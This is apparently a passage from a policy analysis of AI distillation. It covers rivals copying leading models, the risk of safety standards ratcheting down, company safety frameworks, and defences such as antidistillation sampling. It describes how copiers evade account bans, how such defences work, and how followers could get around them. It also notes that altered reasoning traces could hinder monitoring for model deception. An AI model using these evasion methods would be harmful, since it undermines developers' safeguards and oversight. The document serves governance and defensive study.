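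Distillation can make such a rule circular, because the leader can help create the rival that triggers it. A leader releases a model with strong safeguards, a follower trains on its outputs but leaves the safeguards out, and the rule then allows the leader to weaken its own. If the leader uses the weaker safeguards on its next model, raising s from 0.1 to 0.5, that model's direct harm during a four-month lag rises from 4 to 20.

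Rivals can also respond to one another's rules. Williams and colleagues warn that the least responsible developer could set the standard for the industry. In its framework, OpenAI guards against part of this by promising to keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". If one company's safeguards leave 10% of the potential harm and another's leave 30%, OpenAI's condition lets the first relax to 29%. The second, if it has the same rule, can't then use it to justify relaxing further, because its rival is still slightly safer. The condition stops the two from weakening their safeguards indefinitely in response to each other, but one careless company can still lead a careful one to relax almost to its own level.

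Small increases in risk can add up even if no company is careless. If each new model is allowed to be 5% more dangerous than the most dangerous one available, the twentieth could be more than two and a half times as dangerous as the model that set the original baseline. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that a series of small marginal risks could lead developers to release an unacceptably dangerous technology. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* raises a similar concern about comparing new models with the most dangerous existing ones, and finds that developers do not consistently say which baseline they use. Comparing every model with the technology of 2023 would reveal the accumulated increase.

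### Coal that somebody else would dig

Courts have considered much the same argument in disputes over fossil fuels. In *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed four coal leases in Wyoming that would extend the life of two mines. Together, the mines produced about a fifth of America's coal. The Bureau, which manages the land, accepted that burning the coal would release some 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. But it concluded that refusing the leases would make no real difference to national emissions, because other mines would supply the same amount of coal.

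The court called this the "perfect substitution assumption" and rejected it on two grounds. The Bureau had produced no evidence that other mines could replace 230 million tons of coal a year at a comparable price. The court also found the assumption irrational because it contradicted basic supply and demand. If a large supply of cheap coal disappears, the price tends to rise, and power companies burn less coal and more of other fuels. In one scenario from a government forecast that the Bureau had used, coal cost 52% more in 2030 and Americans used 16% less of it. The Bureau had even said that the replacement coal would be more expensive.

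Two years later, in Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning, a mining company made a similar argument in the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales. It wanted to open a mine at Rocky Hill for coking coal, which is used to make steel, and said that if Australia did not supply the coal, new mines in countries such as India and Indonesia would. The judge found that this was not certain. He said substitution would depend on prices and demand, and the court did not have adequate evidence about them. He added that other countries might follow Australia's example and refuse new mines. In the terms used here, the foreign mines might be dependent on the Australian decision.

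The rulings are narrower than they may sound. The Tenth Circuit faulted the Bureau's reasoning but left the leases in force, and under American law the Bureau could still have chosen the more harmful option if it had given rational reasons. The New South Wales court refused permission for the Rocky Hill mine, but said the damage to the landscape and the local community justified refusal even without considering the climate. The judge also found that other existing or approved Australian mines could meet the demand for coking coal. This helped show that steelmakers did not need Rocky Hill, but it also gives some support to the company's claim that somebody else would have supplied the coal.

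Neither court estimated how much of the coal other mines would have replaced. Even if other mines had replaced 90% of the Wyoming coal with equally polluting coal, the leases would have added about 38 million tons of carbon dioxide a year.

AI differs from coal mining in one way that strengthens the substitution argument and another that weakens it. A second mine can double the supply of coal, but one open-weight model can serve any number of users, so a rival's model may replace the leader's more completely than one mine's coal replaces another's. However, an AI developer's release can help its rivals build their models, whereas opening a mine doesn't help other companies open theirs. The lesson from the cases is that anyone who relies on substitution should provide evidence that the substitute would arrive, how soon, and how complete it would be.

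### Is the copier to blame?

A leader might object that it isn't responsible for any of this. If a follower opens accounts under false names, evades bans, copies the leader's model and releases the result without safeguards, the follower is surely to blame for the harm, and blaming the leader seems unfair.

The objection may well be right about blame, but the formula measures causal effect. Suppose the second sweet shop owner breaks into the first owner's kitchen and steals the recipe for the sour sweet. He is to blame for the burglary, and perhaps for most of the tooth decay that follows. But if the first owner knew before she started selling that he would steal the recipe and that she could not stop him, she could foresee how many more sour sweets the children would eat, and blaming him would not reduce that number.

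The objection also conflicts with the defence it is meant to protect. A company that says "the harm will happen anyway" asks people to judge its release by the difference it makes. If the release turns out to make a large difference, the company cannot consistently reply that only blame matters. It could instead argue that it has no duty to prevent other people's wrongdoing, but then the date of a rival's release would be irrelevant.

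That other argument has some force. If people had to give up every useful activity that someone else might abuse, wrongdoers could block almost anything. Many people also think a harm counts for less in your decision when someone else freely chooses to cause it. But the discount has to be very large to remove the problem. If the leader gave the harm from acceleration only a tenth of its full weight, the release in the example would still add 4 + 8 = 12, three times the 4 it adds when acceleration is ignored.

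Blaming the copier also covers only covert distillation. A follower that reads the leader's paper, or funds a project after seeing the leader succeed, breaks no rules, but doing so may bring its release forward by just as many months.

Blame is still useful for deciding whom to punish. Penalties for copying may lengthen L1, so a government can pursue the follower. The leader can still count the acceleration it expects its release to cause when deciding whether to release, and neither step excuses the other party.

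A company can also deserve blame for conduct that made no difference. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who is exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause his cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that he would have fallen ill even if it had protected him. Some courts would still hold all five liable, because otherwise the worker could recover nothing. A developer that matches a rival's dangerous model may likewise add little harm and still share responsibility for it.

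## Does one company's restraint matter if rivals can copy another leader?

Leading AI companies can argue, much as the mine operators would, that one company's restraint achieves nothing. A follower may depend on the leaders as a group without depending on any one of them, so if one company holds back, the follower will learn from another, as DeepSeek and Moonshot reportedly did after Anthropic tightened its defences. This argument is hard to dismiss because it is consistent with the evidence of copying, but it is only partly right. A company acting alone can delay such a follower only until another leader releases a comparable model, while several leaders acting together can delay it for longer.

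### Three leaders and a follower

Suppose three leaders, A, B and C, could release equally capable models at months 0, 3 and 5. A follower copies whichever model comes out first and has its own version without safeguards four months later. If no leader releases a model, the follower finishes one by itself at month 12.

| Who holds back | First model available to copy | Follower arrives | Delay gained |
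|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A's, in month 0 | Month 4 | 0 months |
| B, C or both | A's, in month 0 | Month 4 | 0 months |
| A, or A and C | B's, in month 3 | Month 7 | 3 months |
| A and B | C's, in month 5 | Month 9 | 5 months |
| All three | None | Month 12 | 8 months |

The follower's model arrives three months later if only A holds back, and eight months later if all three companies do. If that model does 10 units of harm a month, as in the earlier example, A's restraint alone avoids 30 units of that harm and joint restraint avoids 80.

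The three months gained equal A's lead over B, so a one-week lead would gain only a week. Amodei has said that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). By that estimate, one company's restraint would usually delay copying rivals by a few months at most.

A can also postpone its release instead of cancelling it. A six-week postponement delays the follower by the full six weeks, because the follower can't copy B's model until B releases it in month 3. After that, waiting longer doesn't let A delay the follower any further.

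### When each cause would be enough

Lawyers often test for causation by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. This "but-for" test gives odd results when several causes would each be enough to produce the harm. Suppose A, B and C could all release at month 0. If A alone holds back, the follower copies B or C and still arrives at month 4. The same is true of B and of C, so by this test none of them speeds up the follower, even though together they bring its model forward by eight months.

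The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined such excuses in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He found "if I don't do it, someone else will" very hard to rebut for anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences. He also considered the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter, using a story that Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) retells. A hundred bandits raid a village of a hundred people, and each bandit eats one villager's plate of a hundred baked beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. Each claims to have harmed nobody, because no villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but the villagers go just as hungry as before.

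Glover answers by counting each bandit's contribution as a fraction of the harm instead of as zero. He called this the Principle of Divisibility, according to *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of course notes from Pomona College. Each bandit is then responsible for a hundred beans, or one villager's lunch.

The AI companies' excuse differs from the bandit's because a bandit who stays at home leaves a hundred beans on the plates, while A's restraint doesn't change the follower's date if B and C are ready too. The bandit would be in A's position if the others would eat his share. Under the Principle of Divisibility, he could still be held responsible for a hundred beans, but that wouldn't show that staying at home would have fed anybody.

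*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) deals with this harder case. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shot makes a difference given the other, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither person acted wrongly. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm somebody. He limited responsibility to the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. When all three leaders are ready at month 0, that group is A, B and C, and it excludes companies that had nothing the follower could copy.

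Parfit later changed his mind. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft, he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that moral theory never needs to appeal to the effects of a group's acts. Each person can instead ask what the others might do. If holding back requires no sacrifice, cannot make matters worse and might help if others join in, it is the best choice even when they probably won't. If it requires a sacrifice, the chance that they will join matters. *Overdetermination and Obligation* also rejects Parfit's original view, but argues that people's intentions determine whether they act wrongly in such cases.

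Parfit's later approach is easier for a company to use. In the staggered example, B gains nothing by holding back if A releases. If A holds back, B gains two months when C releases and five when C doesn't. Suppose B sees a 30% chance that A will hold back and, in that case, an even chance that C will too. B's expected gain is

0.3 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 5) = 1.05 months

So B would be wrong to count its restraint as worthless merely because A will probably release.

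### Sharing out the eight months

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, is one way to divide a joint result among those who produced it. If the companies decided to hold back one after another, each would get credit for the months its decision added. A company's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order.

| Order of decisions | A adds | B adds | C adds |
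|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 5 | 2 | 1 |

A gets the most credit because none of the eight months is possible without it. It gets full credit for the first three months, half the credit for the next two, which also require B, and a third of the credit for the last three, which require all three parties.

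These shares measure each company's contribution to the delay, but whether A should hold back depends on what B and C will do. Suppose restraint is worthwhile for A only if it delays the follower by more than four months. If B and C are going to release anyway, A's restraint adds only three months, so it isn't worthwhile even though A's share is five. If B and C are certain to hold back, A's restraint moves the follower from month 4 to month 12, and the eight-month delay makes it worthwhile.

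Parfit made the same point in *Reasons and Persons* with an example of a mine rescue. Four people are enough to save a hundred trapped miners. A fifth rescuer who joined them could claim a share of 20 lives, but he should go and save ten people elsewhere, because the miners will survive without him. If he were one of only four possible rescuers, his share would be 25, but all hundred miners would die if he left.

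### Would B release on the same date?

The example so far has assumed that B releases at month 3 whatever A does. This treats the two leaders as independent, just as the original defence treated leader and follower. There are reasons to doubt this. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as an admission that Anthropic induces others to race. OpenAI had earlier promised to bring releases forward in response to DeepSeek's R1. If B would slip from month 3 to month 5 without A's release, A can gain five months by holding back on its own.

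B may also be unaffected, as OpenAI probably was when it released GPT-5.5 within weeks of the Mythos Preview announcement. Alternatively, B may see an opportunity and hurry. If B moved up to month 2, A would gain only two months.

B might also copy the restraint itself. Amodei writes that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies almost always become more interested in it. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. A company also gives up much less by copying a popular practice than by forgoing a release. By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. But Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November,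 according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), so followers already had other recent models to learn from.

A company can influence its rivals before anyone releases anything. In a 1988 draft, Parfit considers two gunmen who agree in advance that both will shoot. Neither would have fired without the other's agreement, so each does wrong by agreeing, even though his own bullet later makes no difference. AI companies can have a similar effect on each other without a secret pact. If company A announces that it must release its model because company B will, B has another reason to release.

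### Holding back together

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all of them do worse if everyone defects. The three-leader example differs slightly from this but can end just as badly. Suppose each company values a month of delay at 1 and loses 4 by holding back. If all three hold back, each gets 8 − 4 = 4. But C would get 5 by releasing, because A and B still delay the follower to month 9 and C avoids the loss of 4. Once C releases, B gets 1 by holding back and 3 by releasing, so it releases too. A would then get 3 − 4 = −1 by holding back, so it also does better to release, and all three end up with 0.

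If holding back reduced C's payoff by only 2, C would get 6 by staying in the agreement and 5 by leaving, so the agreement could last. Proposals for joint restraint therefore have to reduce what companies lose by holding back, or make defection difficult.

On 28 July 2026, employees of several leading AI companies asked for this kind of coordination in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,200 signatures within a day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter asked the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The signatories wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, but did not promise to use it. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

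Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, followed in September with three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The evaluators matter to the larger plan because they could tell B and C whether A was keeping its word. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they sell.

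Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but said companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would be enough to slow the follower in the example, since it copies only released models. It would do less to slow a follower that hires the leaders' staff or acts on news of their results.

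In his November sequel, Amodei proposes legislation, including a waiting period before companies may use a new frontier model to improve later ones. He recommends 60 to 90 days, The Straits Times reports, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own.

Each leader would lose less under a law that slowed them all equally than by holding back alone. If the law delayed all three leaders by two months, they would release at months 2, 5 and 7, and the follower would arrive at month 6. A would delay the follower just as much by waiting two months alone, but it would lose two months of the lead over B that it would keep under the law. But a waiting period might not delay releases by its full length, because companies could continue to improve their models in other ways.

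Without a law, companies can promise to hold back if their rivals do. Tech Trenches dismissed an earlier Anthropic pledge of this kind as "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. The criticism is fair if the pledge binds only when every rival agrees. But A and B could agree to hold back without C and still gain five months. An agreement between B and C would gain nothing, because the follower would copy A. The effect of an agreement therefore depends mainly on how soon the first company outside it releases.

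### Followers outside the agreement

The follower in the example never joins the agreement, and it arrives at month 12 even if every leader keeps to it. Real followers may not join either. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's Global Times called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. If followers will finish anyway, joint restraint only delays them, and the length of the delay depends on how long they would need alone.

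| Follower finishes alone in | Gain if only A holds back | Gain if all three hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | 2 months | 2 months |
| Month 12 | 3 months | 8 months |
| Month 24 | 3 months | 20 months |

If the follower could finish by month 6, B and C would add nothing by joining A. Coordination between leaders is worth much more than one company's restraint only if followers depend heavily on the leaders as a group.

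mtslive, in *America First*, points out a tension in the American debate. Some of the people who fear that China would overtake a slower America also say that Chinese developers make progress by copying American models. If the copying explains most of that progress, American companies could slow the whole field without a treaty. mtslive calls this speculation and would like somebody to measure how much of each foreign release derives from public American models.

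Both claims could be partly true. Anthropic attributes Chinese laboratories' closeness to American ones to smuggled chips and computing power in foreign data centres as well as to distillation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's view that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a long halt could let a follower with its own chips and engineers overtake the American companies. They might preserve their lead if they withheld their models but kept developing them, as mtslive suggests.

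Amodei rejects a complete halt, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He would hold talks with China while keeping export controls on chips. Mowshowitz agrees that America has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. If chip controls delayed the follower's own date from month 12 to month 15, joint restraint by the three leaders would gain 11 months instead of eight. But the controls might also make China less willing to join an agreement.

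## What should a company check before it cites a rival's model?

Unless the leading companies agree on common limits or governments impose them, each company decides for itself how much weight to give a rival's model. Most leading companies have published a safety framework, a document that sets out how they will test and handle dangerous models. Several of these frameworks include provisions for a less careful rival. These provisions generally require some evidence about the rival's model, but they don't require the company to check whether its own releases helped produce it.

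### What four frameworks permit

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit clause on rivals. Anthropic's current policy, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* let a rival's model affect decisions in other ways.

| Company and date of text | What a rival's model permits | What the company must show first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Weaker safeguards for the capability concerned | The rival has built or released such a model without comparable safeguards, and weaker safeguards would not meaningfully raise overall risk |
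| Anthropic, July 2026 | Going ahead although the industry's total risk is high | How its models and safeguards compare with competitors', and what the benefits of continuing are |
| Google, September 2025 | Weaker security for the model's weights | Its model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta, April 2026 | Nothing expressly, but it can lower the measured risk | Test results for comparable models |

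Williams and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's clause in full. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that a rival has acted, so a model it expects does not count. OpenAI must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support that claim. In its summary of the clause, OpenAI mentions only a rival that "releases" a high-risk system, but the full text also covers a rival that has developed one without releasing it. That wording is too broad, because outside attackers cannot use an unreleased model unless somebody steals it.

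Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it, and it may not last. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the whole framework as its models approached or crossed the danger thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Three months earlier, OpenAI (2026) had called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

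Since February 2026, Anthropic has promised to publish regular risk reports. In them, it must assess the risk that remains after safeguards, regardless of what rivals are doing. If it finds that the industry's total risk is high and justifies going ahead partly because its own contribution to that risk is small, it must add a comparison with competitors. It must also describe what it has done to warn the public and to push for regulation. When this reasoning plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

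Anthropic also promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research. If it has such a model, or will soon have one, and is in the lead, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise applies only if there is "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", so it doesn't bind Anthropic when rivals' progress is uncertain. It also ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a follower that caught up by training on Claude would end it. The second promise applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. This promise doesn't apply if even one rival with such a model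 can't make that case. Anthropic can still pause in other circumstances and says it would strongly consider doing so.

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy treated copying as a security problem and included a commitment to protect even less capable models against distillation. Anthropic removed that commitment in October 2024 because those models had not reached dangerous capabilities, but said distillation remained a concern for stronger ones. The current provisions on competitors do not address that concern.

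Google's clause, as Williams and colleagues quote it from version 3.0, applies when a model lacks "capabilities meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security". This compares the model with ones people can already use, which is stricter than relying on a forecast. Google also removed a line from an earlier version that said its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review of the April 2026 update, still criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

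Meta has changed its test the most. Under its first framework, a model was critically dangerous only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Two equally dangerous models could both avoid that label, because an attacker without one could use the other. Similarly, neither of Parfit's two gunmen made a difference, because the other would have killed the victim anyway. In April 2026 Meta largely replaced its original condition with a new one, that the model would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, which both models could meet.

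Meta still uses more than one baseline. In its hacking scenarios, it considers what would be feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities". In its uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task, the comparison group may use existing AI models. If that group has a rival's equally capable model, the study may show no added help, even though either model would help far more than a textbook.

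### How small steps add up

Each comparison with a rival's model can be accurate while the total risk keeps growing. Suppose the technology of 2023 carries a risk of 10 on some scale, and the most dangerous model available today carries a risk of 20. Companies A and B take turns releasing models, and each allows its new model to exceed the risk of the most dangerous existing one by 5.

| Release | Risk | Added to the most dangerous existing model | Added to the technology of 2023 |
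|---|---|---|---|
| A's first | 25 | 5 | 15 |
| B's first | 30 | 5 | 20 |
| A's second | 35 | 5 | 25 |
| B's second | 40 | 5 | 30 |
| A's third | 45 | 5 | 35 |
| B's third | 50 | 5 | 40 |

Both companies might have refused at the start to go from 20 to 50, but neither faces that choice. Each release raises the baseline for the next one, and nothing lowers it again. Williams and colleagues compare this to a frog in slowly heating water, and note that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of "risk creep".

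Dependence speeds up the ratchet. If each company would need six months to make its next model independently, the sixth release would come 30 months after the first. If learning from each other cuts that to four months, the sixth release would come after 20. None of the six assessments would show the difference, because each measures the size of the step, not how soon the next one follows. In its second assessment, Company A would even count B's first model as part of the background, although A had helped B build it.

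European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, a rule that Williams and colleagues cite. A railway therefore has to match good practice, and standards can only rise. An AI company that measures itself against its least careful rival can meet its standard with practices only slightly better, or even slightly worse, than that rival's.

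Anthropic uses a fixed baseline, like the one in the table's last column, for its threshold on novel biological and chemical weapons. In a footnote, it suggests comparing a model's help with "a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023". But a fixed baseline doesn't show what difference a company's own release would make now, so the company needs both figures. Publishing them doesn't stop the ratchet, because Anthropic's policy allows it to report that the total risk is high and still go ahead if the board and the trust agree.

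### The case for considering rivals

A company that ignored its rivals could also do harm by falling behind and losing influence. Anthropic's example does seem to have some influence, since OpenAI promised to match its commitment on outside evaluators and might not have done so if Anthropic's models had been weak. A rival's conduct can also raise a company's standards. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that works much better than its own and costs no more to introduce.

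Safeguards are expensive, too. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Filters also refuse some legitimate requests. If anyone can download an equally dangerous model, a company may be spending money and inconveniencing its customers for very little protection.

Written clauses also make it easier for a company to be honest. A company that can't take rivals into account may feel the pressure Karnofsky described to find that its models lack dangerous capabilities. It is better for a company to admit that its model is dangerous and explain why it is releasing the model anyway, because outsiders can then dispute the explanation.

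These are good reasons to have a clause, but they do not show that a particular release is worthwhile. In the earlier example with a 25% chance of dependence, releasing the model added 24 units of expected harm, which the company's influence and the model's other benefits would have to outweigh. Williams and colleagues add that strong safeguards can attract customers and staff. They also warn that a company that recognised a risk and later weakened its protections would struggle to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable.

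### Five checks

A company that wants to cite a rival's model should answer five questions first.

1. Has the rival released the model, or does the company only expect it to? Today's decision cannot change when a public model came out, but it may change the date of a future one.
2. Does the rival's model match the company's in the dangerous capability itself? Otherwise attackers cannot use it as a substitute, however well it does on general tests.
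3. Did the rival have access to the company's outputs? If it did, the company may have helped to create the risk it is citing.
4. Could the rival's model have arrived as soon without them? A follower may have copied a great deal and saved very little time.
5. Would the planned release hasten the rival's next model? Even a company that is only matching a rival may give it something new to copy.

For the first check, a company relying on a forecast should write down when the rival's model would appear under each of its own two choices, with a range for each date. Forecasts of rivals' progress can be badly wrong. Analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Claude Fable 5 until early 2027, but Kimi K3 came close in July 2026. If a forecast is too early instead, a company could weaken its safeguards to match a model that doesn't appear for another year.

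Kimi K3 also shows why the second check matters. It nearly matched Fable 5 on Epoch AI's general index, but scored less than half as much as the leading American models on a test involving flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. A company would have been wrong to cite K3's general score to justify weaker safeguards against hacking.

Williams and colleagues advise against trusting what rivals publish about their models, since companies use different tests and may exaggerate. They add that a rival may keep some of its safeguards confidential, so outsiders can easily underestimate how many it has. The company should therefore run its own tests on the rival's model, with the safeguards that attackers would face. For an open-weight model, that means testing a version with the refusals trained out. The company should also test the two models together. Meta says it may examine how risks arise when people split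 a task between several models.

The company can begin the third check with its own logs. Even if they show no sign of the rival, it may have bought other customers' transcripts, as SenseTime reportedly did. A thorough check would also cover papers, former staff and public announcements, because the rival may have learned from those instead.

The fourth check is the hardest, and the company should give its answer as a range of months. It could look for experiments like R1-Zero, in which a follower trained a model without copied reasoning, or see whether the rival's progress slowed after it lost access to a teacher model. Often the evidence will support only a wide range, such as zero to five months. That is still useful, because in the earlier example a delay of 12 days was enough for the harm from acceleration to match the direct harm.

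If the rival's model is already public, the third and fourth answers don't change how much harm matching it would add today. They help with the fifth check, because a follower that depended on the company's last release will probably depend on its next. The fifth check is especially important for a company that plans to weaken its safeguards. Anthropic's filters may be one reason K3 had few examples of hacking to learn from. If a leader relaxed such filters because a rival's model already had some hacking ability, the rival could collect the examples it lacked and train a model that was much better at hacking.

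Suppose a leading AI company had wanted to relax its safeguards against hacking in September 2026, citing GLM-5.3. That model's weights were already public, and nobody could withdraw them. It had come close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test on V8 flaws, but another analysis put it six to seven months behind the best closed models. Its developer, Z.ai, had probably had access to American models' outputs, and nobody had published an estimate of how much time those outputs had saved.

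Given those answers, the leader could reasonably have stopped blocking hacking tasks that GLM-5.3 performed just as well in the leader's own tests. It would have had no good reason to unblock harder tasks, and doing so could have given Z.ai training examples for its next model.

A company that wants to release its model has a stake in the answers, so someone else should check them. Anthropic's required comparison with competitors would be a good place to publish them. Anthropic's trust can already ask for an outside review of any section of a risk report, and could do so whenever the company cites a rival.

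### Matching the precaution to the channel

If a release would help followers, the company may be able to change how it releases the model. Each precaution affects only some of the ways followers learn.

| Precaution | Copied outputs | Copied methods | Proof of possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict access to approved users | Limits them | No effect | No effect |
| Hide the chain of thought | Limits the most useful ones | Little effect | No effect |
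| Delay the technical paper | No effect | Delays them | No effect |
| Keep the model in-house but announce its results | Prevents them, barring leaks | Depends on the details given | No effect |
| Keep the model in-house and say nothing | Prevents them, barring leaks | Prevents them, barring leaks | Limits it until the news gets out |

A company can easily choose a precaution that does not block the way its rivals learn from it. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, it made the model's outputs hard to copy, but it also told every competitor what the model could do.

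A company can keep rivals from learning that something is possible only by staying silent about its results, but silence conflicts with other safety commitments. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an in-house model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, including the automation of AI research. It may remove details that could endanger the public, but rivals can still learn something from the fact that the analysis exists. People also need warning to prepare for a dangerous capability. One compromise is to tell officials privately, as Meta plans to do by giving authorities a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. A government can then act on the information without every rival learning of it, though officials may leak it.

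### Can a leader make its outputs hard to copy?

A leader can also alter what its model writes so that customers can use the text but students learn less from it. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) developed one such method in *Antidistillation Sampling*. Before the teacher chooses each word, the method estimates how much that word would harm a student that trained on it. It then makes the harmful words more likely. Leaving aside the temperature setting, each word w gets a weight of

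p(w) · exp(λ · D(w))

and the method divides the weights by their total to get the new probabilities. Here p(w) is the teacher's ordinary probability, λ sets the strength of the defence, and D(w) is the estimated harm to the student.

The leader doesn't know which student a follower will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in. It shifts this model's weights by a small amount, ε, in the direction that makes its answers worse, and sees which words become more likely:

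D(w) = (log q′(w) − log q(w)) / ε

In this formula, q and q′ are the stand-in's probabilities before and after the shift. If a worse student would be more likely to write a word, training on that word should tend to make a student worse.

Suppose that after a step in a calculation, the teacher would normally continue with "Check" 55% of the time and "So" 45% of the time. If D is −1 for "Check" and +1 for "So", and λ is 0.5, the probability of "Check" falls to 31% and that of "So" rises to 69%. The teacher may still reach the right answer, but its written reasoning contains fewer checks for a student to imitate.

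In tests on maths problems, students trained on the altered traces did much worse than students trained on ordinary ones. The teacher's accuracy was similar in both cases. A stronger setting harmed the students more but also made the teacher less accurate. The models were small, and a follower's student may differ from the stand-in more than the test students did.

Later in 2025 Ding, Cui and colleagues tested a milder defence in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*. A small model rewrote the teacher's traces, removing the teacher's remarks to itself and reordering intermediate conclusions. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 46.9% on AIME 2024 after training on the rewritten traces, compared with 54.2% after training on the originals. The difference is about two questions out of 30, so the rewritten traces would still have been useful to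 a follower.

Followers can also respond to such defences by having another model rewrite the traces in a more helpful form, or by using the damaged traces only to get started and relying on reinforcement learning afterwards. Neither defence stops a follower from using the teacher to write new problems or grade answers.

Blocking accounts reduces how many outputs a follower can collect, but it has to work extremely well. Even a 99% cut, the upper end of Anthropic's early estimate for its own defences, would leave 230,000 of Moonshot's 23 million exchanges. That is more than 200 times as many examples as Muennighoff and colleagues used to improve a model's reasoning, though the remaining exchanges may be less useful. Followers may also switch to another leader, as DeepSeek and Moonshot reportedly did.

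Even so, a defence that delays a follower by a month or two may be worth having, because each month of delay in the earlier example avoided a net 9 units of harm.

### Who pays for the defences

Defenses against distillation can also burden customers. A programmer who cannot see a model's reasoning will find it harder to work out why it made a mistake, and altered reasoning may mislead her. Identity checks inconvenience all customers and may exclude small ones who lack the right documents.

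A company may easily mistake researchers for copiers, because researchers do some of the things OpenAI watches for. Measuring a model's accuracy involves scoring thousands of responses, and testing its safety may involve trying to extract its reasoning. If a company bans these researchers, the public loses independent evidence about the model.

Altered outputs could also spoil the research of people who keep their access. Safety researchers read chains of thought for signs that a model is planning to deceive its users. If a defence has changed the text, they cannot tell whether an odd step came from the model's reasoning or from the defence.

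Delaying publication harms outsiders in a similar way, because other scientists cannot check claims they have not seen. A delay meant to slow a large rival may slow university researchers much more, even though they pose little threat. The lack of public training code similarly delayed EleutherAI's volunteers much longer than Meta.

A leader can reduce these costs by giving approved researchers unaltered outputs and early copies of its papers. But a company that picks its own examiners may pick friendly ones. Anthropic requires outside reviewers of its risk reports to have no financial interest in the company, and gives its trust the power to approve them. A leader could use the same rules to decide who sees its models' full reasoning.
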